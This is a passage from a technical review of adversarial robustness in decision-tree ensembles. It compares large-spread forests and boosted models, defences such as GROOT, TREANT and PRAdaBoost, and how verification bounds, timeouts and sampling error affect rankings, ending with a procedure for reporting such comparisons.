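| large-spread, majority vote | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) |
| large-spread, boosted | O(N) | NP-hard, but fast if the attacker may change few features | NP-hard, but fast if distances need few decimal places |

### Accuracy and robustness of the voting forests

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread forests. When Calzavara and colleagues tried to select trees from standard random forests, any two trees violated the large-spread condition, because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their training algorithm therefore also moves thresholds that are too close together, but it can fail if a forest has too many of these conflicts. For 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest ε, training took 137 seconds on MNIST and about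 half an hour on web spam.

The experiments used forests of 25 and 101 trees on four two-class datasets: T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, the malware dataset REWEMA, and web spam. The ordinary forests were verified with SILVA, which is exact under ℓ∞ if it finishes, with a limit of one second per input. The table shows the results for 101 trees at the largest ε. A range means some inputs were still undecided.

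| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Across all 24 combinations of dataset, size and ε, the large-spread forest was at least as robust as the ordinary one, and in 18 of them it lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. On web spam, the large-spread forest with 101 trees was better than the one with 25 at the smallest ε but worse at the largest. At ε = 0.0006, the 25-tree forest had an accuracy of 89% and a robust accuracy of 85%, both higher than with 101 trees. The thresholds of each additional tree have to fit between those of the others, which is harder when ε is large.

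Some of the added robustness comes from a different choice of features. On REWEMA, the ordinary forests relied on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests relied more on categories and ranks, for which a small change rarely crosses a threshold.

### Accuracy and robustness of the boosted ensembles

For boosted models, the training program is a modified version of LightGBM, a widely used boosting library. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold on that feature that would be too close. Under ℓ∞, the large-spread models matched the accuracy of the best ordinary boosted models in all nine tests, at 97% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on the other two datasets. SILVA had ten seconds per input for the ordinary models:

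| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 92–94% | 96% | large-spread |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 69–93% | 89% | unknown |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 47–89% | 88% | unknown |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98% | 99% | large-spread |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 91–95% | 98% | large-spread |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 75–95% | 97% | large-spread |
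| webspam | 0.0004 | 82–98% | 97% | unknown |
| webspam | 0.0006 | 71–97% | 97% | unknown |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 61–97% | 96% | unknown |

In five of the nine tests, the ordinary model might be as robust as the large-spread one, or slightly more so. The results therefore show that the spacing makes robustness easier to establish, but only four show that it also makes the model more robust.

Under ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the large-spread models were up to 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones, and in two tests on Fashion-MNIST they were also less robust. Their robust accuracy was 85% rather than 86% with three changed features, and 66% rather than 72% for ℓ₁ changes of up to 0.15. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* attributes such cases to the large-spread models being much smaller than the ordinary ones.

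Boosted ensembles did considerably better than the voting forests. On the web spam dataset at ε = 0.0006, with 101 trees in each model, boosting raised accuracy from 85% to 97% and robust accuracy from 82% to 96%. Boosting helps because each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

All these experiments use two classes, which the conference's reviewers noted as a limitation. With more classes, the pairwise comparisons combine trees from different classes, so the spacing would have to hold across the trees of every class. With ten classes and a hundred trees for each, a thousand trees would have to share the available thresholds.

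### Time saved, and inputs left undecided

Calzavara and colleagues tested SILVA with several time limits on the MNIST forest with 101 trees at ε = 0.015. With one second per image, SILVA left 434 of about 4,200 test images undecided. Raising the limit to one minute reduced this to 190, and three minutes reduced it to 166. The same 166 were still undecided after ten minutes each. With limits of one minute per image and 64 GB of memory, SILVA took 14,448 seconds to process the whole test set. CARVE verified every image on the large-spread forest in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB.

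*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* compares the time needed to verify 500 inputs on a large-spread boosted model and on an ordinary one with the same number of trees and nodes. At the largest ε, the ordinary model took 3,448 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and 2,142 seconds on web spam, while the large-spread model took 4 seconds on each. On MNIST, SILVA was at least as fast as the new program.

These comparisons run the two programs on different models, so part of the speedup may come from the model. Running SILVA on the large-spread models as well would separate the two effects. Model size also affects verification time. On the best ordinary model for web spam, the MILP exceeded its limit of ten seconds per input on more than 90% of inputs under ℓ₀. On the ordinary model that matched the large-spread one in size, the MILP took 902 seconds for 500 inputs, or less than two seconds each. Training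 a smaller ordinary model may therefore be enough to get exact answers.

### A different model with a known robustness

A proof about a large-spread ensemble does not apply to an ordinary ensemble that someone already uses. Using a large-spread ensemble is an option only for people who can still choose their model, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what they give up.

On REWEMA, SILVA finished verifying the ordinary forest, so both forests' robust accuracies are exact, and the large-spread restriction wasn't needed to find them. The ordinary forest is 98% accurate without attacks and 78% accurate under attack, while the large-spread forest is 88% accurate in both cases. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs in the worst possible way, the ordinary forest gets 98 − 20q percent right, so it is better unless they alter more than half of all inputs. For the web spam forests with 101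 trees, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 90% of inputs altered.

The restriction is much easier to justify for the boosted web spam models. The ordinary and large-spread models both have an accuracy of 99%. At ε = 0.0008, SILVA could prove only 61% of inputs robust for the ordinary model, although the true figure may be as high as 97%. The large-spread model has a known robust accuracy of 96%, so it gives a far higher guarantee without losing any accuracy.

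## Studies that compare defences, and when a bound can rank them

A large-spread ensemble is robust partly because a rule limits where its trees may split. Most other defences change how training chooses the splits, without restricting the model in this way. To show that a defence works, researchers need robustness figures for several models, but a fast bound may be looser for one model than for another.

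### Five defences and how their authors measured them

Ordinary training scores a split by how well it separates the classes. A common score is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the same side of the split have different labels, averaged over both sides in proportion to their size. Lower is better. Suppose a split puts 6 legitimate emails on the left, and 2 legitimate emails and 10 spam messages on the right. Its score is 0.19. If 4 of the spam messages are close enough to the threshold for a spammer to move them to the left, the score worsens to 0.43. Robust training would therefore choose a split that scores 0.30 and has no messages near its threshold over this one, although ordinary training would not.

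Chen and colleagues introduced worst-case scoring of splits in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Finding the split with the best worst case would take exponential time, so they approximate the worst case, both for single trees and for XGBoost models. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that the approximation has no guarantee. However, the robustness figures for the finished models came from the exact MILP.

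**GROOT**, the method in Vos and Verwer's *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), replaces the search for the worst case with a formula. A split is least useful when both sides have the same mix of classes. In the email example, 6 of the 8 legitimate emails are on the left, so the spammer would ideally have 7.5 of the 10 spam messages there too. Only 4 can move, so the worst case is that all 4 move. The 2020 preprint presents GROOT as a method for single trees. The conference version adds random forests and covers 14 tabular datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It reports better adversarial accuracy on the tabular data and training times several orders of magnitude shorter than earlier methods. The code's PyPI page, *groot-trees*, describes a direct check for single trees and the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues, so the software can measure robustness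 exactly.

**TREANT**, a 2020 method by Calzavara and colleagues, lets the user describe the attacker with rules for each feature and a total budget. Training directly minimises the loss under attack. According to Vos and Verwer's preprint, TREANT computes all possible attacks in advance, which takes exponential time.

Andriushchenko and Hein train deeper boosted trees using the tree-by-tree bound, which adds up the worst leaf value each tree can reach. They choose each new tree to reduce the resulting upper limit on the loss, then prune it so that the limit is certain to fall. For two-class models, they report both the exact error from a MILP and the error from the bound.

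**PRAdaBoost**, the boosting method in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022), builds each tree by counting the training inputs that an attacker can push into a wrong leaf. The count covers the whole tree, so protecting an input at one split doesn't improve the count if the input is already exposed elsewhere. The boosting step uses a per-tree bound like Andriushchenko and Hein's. Training on n inputs takes O(n log n) time instead of O(n²). Guo and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as an exact quantity and measure it with Vos and Verwer's implementation. They report one figure for each model, without lower and upper limits.

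Guo and colleagues call a training method "provably robust" if it minimises the true worst-case loss or an upper bound on it. They exclude GROOT and robust splitting because they prove that the worst-case Gini score corresponds to a lower bound on a worst-case loss. With both methods, the training error under attack sometimes rose as the trees grew. But "provably robust" describes only how a model was trained, so a verifier may prove that a GROOT forest is robust on an input where a model from a "provably robust" method is fragile.

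### The 2025 comparison

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods and measured the robustness of each exactly, by solving the MILP with the open-source solver SCIP. They used the Wine (178 samples), Ionosphere (351) and German Credit (1,000) datasets, and samples of 10,000 from the Adult, Microsoft malware and IEEE-CIS fraud datasets. For each dataset, they looked for the ε at which attacks would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly.

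They tuned every method for both ordinary and adversarial accuracy, and repeated the experiment seven times with the same test set. Each method had 48 hours per dataset for tuning, training and verification combined. The table shows median ordinary accuracy followed by median adversarial accuracy, in percent.

| Training method | Wine | Ionosphere | German Credit | Adult | Malware | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
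| ordinary forest | 97 / 86 | 92 / 83 | 73 / 70 | 85 / 84 | 58 / 41 | 77 / 10 |
| ordinary boosted trees | 93 / 84 | 85 / 80 | 69 / 66 | 81 / 81 | 56 / 45 | 76 / 3 |
| GROOT forest | 97 / 86 | 94 / 92 | 70 / 69 | 85 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 77 / 76 |
| forest with robust splitting | 95 / 88 | 94 / 88 | 74 / 71 | 85 / 85 | 60 / 57 | 76 / 73 |
| forest trained on noisy data | 98 / 84 | 92 / 88 | 78 / 50 | – | – | – |
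| TREANT forest | 91 / 77 | 91 / 88 | 69 / 66 | – | – | – |
| Robust Boost | 94 / 83 | 92 / 90 | 73 / 72 | 85 / 85 | 60 / 60 | 78 / 78 |
| boosted trees with robust splitting | 95 / 87 | 91 / 80 | 73 / 70 | 85 / 85 | 59 / 46 | 74 / 41 |

Gerlach and colleagues conclude that GROOT forests and Robust Boost, Andriushchenko and Hein's method for stumps, are the most robust overall, closely followed by TREANT and the forests with robust splitting. They could not explain why robust splitting helped boosted trees so little. On Wine, German Credit and Adult, an ordinary forest with well-chosen settings was about as robust as most of the defended models.

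On the fraud data, the ordinary forest lost 87% of its correct predictions, although the target was 10%. Perhaps many inputs lie at almost the same distance from a threshold, so the success rate of attacks jumps at a particular ε. The estimated ε varied by only about 2% between repetitions, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a slightly smaller ε could make the ordinary forest look nearly as good as the defended ones.

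A model can also score well under attack by predicting the most common class almost every time. Because results varied widely between runs, Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models on the fraud data did this. Robust Boost has equal medians for ordinary and adversarial accuracy on three datasets. A model that always predicts the same class would also have equal accuracies, so it would be useful to compare the medians with the share of the most common class in each dataset.

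Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Most forests took roughly ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted trees. GROOT forests and forests with robust splitting took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. For Robust Boost, verification was about ten times faster than training, and it could have been faster still, because stumps can be verified without a MILP.

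It is uncertain why forests and boosted trees differed. Gerlach and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and training method, because tuning gave the methods different numbers and depths of trees. Still, exact verification was feasible for most of these models, so the comparison did not need a fast bound.

### When slow methods drop out

TREANT and the noisy forests didn't finish in time on the three largest datasets, so averaging each method's available results would be misleading. On the three datasets where both have results, GROOT's adversarial accuracy averages 82.3% and TREANT's averages 77.0%. GROOT's average over all six datasets is 77.5%, which would make the two look about equal.

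In the study by Guo and colleagues, averaging each method over the datasets it finished would put two methods in the wrong order. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees didn't finish within 12 hours on 3 of the 18 datasets, all 3 made from CIFAR-10 photographs. They average 80.3% over the other 15, compared with 79.2% for PRAdaBoost over all 18. But PRAdaBoost averages 81.3% on the same 15, so it is ahead.

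Guo and colleagues don't report an average for methods with missing results, but they do count wins, ties and losses, and these counts have the opposite bias. Their single-tree method has 16 wins, 1 tie and 1 loss against TREANT, which finished on only five datasets. The other 13 must therefore count as wins, leaving 3 wins, 1 tie and 1 loss where both methods have a result. PRAdaBoost's 9 wins against Andriushchenko and Hein's method also appear to include the three missing results. Failing to finish is a real disadvantage, but it isn't evidence of how robust the finished model would have been.

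A time limit can also favour models that are easy to verify, even if every method finishes. Tuning in the 2025 study included verifying each candidate model. A method whose models take a tenth of the time to verify can try more settings within 48 hours, so the boosted methods may have been better tuned than the forests. Gerlach and colleagues also kept methods that timed out in only a few repetitions. If the runs that finished had smaller or simpler models, the medians would not represent what the method usually produces.

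### Whether a bound is equally loose for every model

If a bound were always 80% of r*, it would rank models correctly despite being loose. The 2019 measurements by Chen and colleagues can be used to test whether bounds behave this way, because they include a standard and a robustly trained model for each dataset. The table shows how many times larger the robust model's average radius is than the standard model's.

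| Dataset | Increase in r* | Increase in the clique bound |
|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.90-fold | 1.92-fold |
| diabetes | 2.29-fold | 2.60-fold |
| ijcnn1 | 1.20-fold | 1.23-fold |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 5.5-fold | 6.7-fold |
| webspam | 20-fold | 22-fold |
| covtype | 1.64-fold | 1.45-fold |

In the first five rows, the bound overstates the improvement because it is tighter for the robust model. Rounding could explain the difference on three of these datasets. For example, webspam's standard bound of 0.0005 could be anything from 0.00045 to 0.00055. On diabetes and MNIST 2 vs. 6, the difference is too large to be explained by rounding. On covtype, the bound understates the improvement, but r* is averaged over 50 inputs and the bound over 500, so different samples may be the cause.

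The clique bound ranks the robust model first on all nine datasets, whereas the much looser LP relaxation gets the order wrong on HIGGS. In these experiments, the clique bound ranged from 66% to 100% of r*, so two models with the same r* could have bounds that differ by a factor of up to 1.5. The increases on ijcnn1 and covtype are smaller than a factor of 1.5, so the bounds alone would not have been convincing evidence that the robust model has the larger r* there. On later models, the ratio fell as low as 46%, so the bounds could differ by more than a factor of two even when r* is the same.

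Andriushchenko and Hein's results show the same effect at a fixed ε. They trained one boosted model normally, one on a mixture of original and attacked inputs (adversarial training), and one using the tree-by-tree bound. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy from the MILP, followed by the percentage verified accuracy from the bound.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training against the bound |
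|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 44.8 / 38.3 | 53.2 / 53.2 | 64.3 / 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 62.4 / 52.9 | 75.2 / 75.2 | 78.7 / 78.6 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 9.3 / 4.0 | 91.0 / 90.5 | 98.7 / 98.6 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 10.4 / 0.0 | 84.9 / 84.1 | 96.2 / 95.9 |

Across the eight datasets, the gap reached 10.4 percentage points for ordinary models, but was at most 0.8 points after adversarial training and 0.5 points after training against the bound. The bound ranked the three models correctly on every dataset but exaggerated some of the differences between them. On cod-rna, for example, training against the bound improved robust accuracy by 16.3 points over ordinary training, but verified accuracy by 25.7 points.

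### Training and scoring with the same bound

Training against a bound can make a model more robust, and it can also make the bound tighter. Both effects raise the model's score if it is scored by the same bound. The loan model from the earlier examples shows the second effect on its own. Its tree-by-tree bound is 0.08, although r* is 0.30, because the bound combines two bad leaves that need incompatible incomes. If training moved the income threshold of tree B from 0.58 to 0.65, the second bad leaf would not be reachable until ε = 0.15. The bound would rise to 0.15, but r* would still be 0.30, because the same change in debt would still flip the decision.

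More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.3. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the model trained against the bound places almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where an attack on such a pixel can't cross them. This protects the model and also means the bound has few reachable leaves to combine incorrectly. The other two models often place thresholds close to 0 or 1. The bound is still fairly tight for the adversarially trained model, so a small gap doesn't require training against the bound.

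The choice of score can favour one model over another. For example, Andriushchenko and Hein trained two stump models for Fashion-MNIST shoes, the first against the exact worst-case loss and the second against the stump-by-stump bound. The first led by 1.0 points in robust accuracy (89.2% to 88.2%) but by only 0.3 points in verified accuracy (88.5% to 88.2%), which is computed from the bound. If the bound had been slightly looser for the first model, the second would have ranked higher.

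The same bias can enter through tuning. Gerlach and colleagues suggest saving time by using an approximate verifier, such as the clique method, to choose a model's settings. This would favour settings for which the bound is tight, even if the final evaluation were exact. Using the bound to discard clearly poor candidates and an exact solver to choose among the best few could limit the problem.

### When the figures prove an order

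Let V be a model's verified accuracy, R its robust accuracy and U its accuracy under attack, all on the same test inputs and with the same allowed changes. If model A's verified accuracy is higher than model B's accuracy under attack, then

R(A) ≥ V(A) > U(B) ≥ R(B),

so A is more robust on those inputs. If V(A) is not above U(B), these figures don't prove that A is better, because R(A) could be as low as V(A) and R(B) as high as U(B). More generally, A's true lead lies between V(A) − U(B) and U(A) − V(B). Two verified accuracies alone can't prove an order, and neither can two accuracies under attack.

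Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison with published results for neural networks contains examples of both outcomes. The robust accuracy of their own trees is known exactly because its lower and upper limits are equal, but most of the networks have only a range for theirs. The last column applies the rule above, assuming that all the figures cover the same test images.

| Dataset and ε | Trees | Network | Network's range | More robust |
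|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.5% | Wong and colleagues | 73.1–73.8% | trees |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.5% | Xiao and colleagues | 80.7–92.1% | unknown |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.5% | Gowal and colleagues | 92.0–93.9% | network |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 76.8% | Wong and Kolter | 65.5–68.4% | trees |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 76.8% | Croce and colleagues | 69.3–73.4% | trees |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.3% | Xiao and colleagues | 20.3–26.8% | unknown |
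| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.3% | Wong and colleagues | at least 21.8% | unknown |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.3% | Dvijotham and colleagues | 29.2–32.3% | network |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.3% | Gowal and colleagues | 32.0–34.8% | network |

The trees have higher verified accuracy than six of the nine networks, but they are certain to be more robust than only three of those six. Andriushchenko and Hein write, based on the bounds, that they "systematically" outperform the approach of Xiao and colleagues. The trees have the better guarantee, but the networks may be more robust.

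### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two models have these results on 500 test inputs:

| Model | Verified accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (300 inputs) | 70% (350) | 72% (360) |
| B | 66% (330 inputs) | 66% (330) | 67% (335) |

Model A is 4 points more robust than model B, but its verified accuracy is 6 points lower because the bound fails to verify 50 of A's robust inputs, while it is exact for B. Without the middle column, we would know only that A's lead in robustness is between −7 and +6 points.

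Accuracy under attack gives the correct order here, but a weaker attack on B could change that. If the attack left 74% of B's inputs correctly classified, B would lead in both columns even though A is more robust. So an order isn't necessarily correct just because a bound and an attack both give it.

An exact solver can rank A and B without processing all 500 inputs. Only 60 inputs for A and 5 for B have neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. B has at most 335 robust inputs, so A is certain to be ahead once 36 more proofs bring its total to 336. Of A's 60 unresolved inputs, 50 are robust and 10 are not, so the solver would complete those 36 proofs after at most 46 inputs. If some inputs time out, A may still reach 336, because only 36 of the 50 robust inputs have to be proved robust.

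### Sampling error and differences between studies

Even exact results describe only the tested inputs. At a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 inputs and 6.5 with 50. If two models are tested on separate samples of 500, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a lead of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Testing both models on the same inputs usually reduces this error, because an input that is easy or hard for both doesn't affect the difference. Suppose only A is robust on 40 of the 500 inputs, only B is robust on 20, and the models agree on the rest. A's lead is again 4 points, but its standard error is about 1.5 points.

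Some differences in the 2025 study are smaller than this kind of error. The Wine test set has about 36 samples, so each sample accounts for almost 3 percentage points, and the 2-point lead of robust splitting over GROOT on Wine is less than one sample. The study repeated the training seven times, which shows how much the models vary, but it used the same test set each time, so the repetitions don't show how the result would change with other test inputs.

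Guo and colleagues varied both the training and the test data by running five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. In each round, they divided the data into five parts and tested on each part once. The 25 runs reuse the same data and are not independent, so the significance tests probably make some differences look more certain than they are.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. On the breast-cancer data at ε = 0.3, boosted trees with robust splitting have a robust accuracy of 86.9% in Andriushchenko and Hein's paper and an adversarial accuracy of 70.3% in Guo and colleagues' paper. Andriushchenko and Hein scale the features from 0 to 1, while Guo and colleagues scale them from −1 to 1. The same ε is therefore smaller relative to the feature range in Guo and colleagues' paper, which should have made the accuracy higher there, other things being equal. The training settings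 and data splits probably explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Hein chose their settings on validation data, while Guo and colleagues mostly used settings from earlier papers. It is also unclear what maximum depth Guo and colleagues used for Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees, because their main text gives 8 and their appendix gives 4.

The choice of ε also limits how much a comparison can show. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) describes a ceiling on adversarial accuracy that applies to every model. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in income, 0.50 and 0.58, and the correct decision is to approve one and reject the other. At ε = 0.05, an attacker can change both incomes to 0.54. The model gives only one answer there, so it can't be robust on both applicants. The method finds the largest number of such pairs without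 using any input twice. With 40 pairs among 500 inputs, no model can exceed 92%. A very low ceiling means ε is too large for a useful comparison, and a verified accuracy above the ceiling would indicate an error. The ceiling applies only if the attacker may alter inputs of both classes. GROOT also allows attacks by one class only, which suits cases such as spam, where legitimate senders have no reason to evade the filter.

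### How to report a comparison

The following procedure would let readers see whether a difference comes from the models or from the verifier.

1. Use the same test inputs, feature scale, norm and allowed changes for every model, and count inputs that are misclassified from the start in the same way. Test several values of ε, so that the result doesn't depend on a jump at one of them.
2. Run the same verifier with the same merging settings and computing limits, and run the same attack. Report ordinary accuracy, verified accuracy and accuracy under attack for each model. If one of the models was trained against a bound, also score all of them with a different, preferably exact, verifier.
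3. Report how many inputs remain unresolved for each model, including those that timed out. List methods that didn't finish as missing, and calculate averages and wins only from datasets on which both methods have results.
4. Choose a random subset of inputs before seeing any results, and solve it exactly for every model. This measures how loose the bound is for each one. If the order is still unclear, run the exact solver on the remaining unresolved inputs too.
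5. Train each defence several times with different random seeds and data splits, and give every method a similar tuning effort. Report the variation between runs separately from the sampling error of the test set.
6. Call A more robust than B on the tested inputs only if A's verified accuracy is above B's accuracy under attack, or if exact results show it. Otherwise, give the range of A's possible lead.
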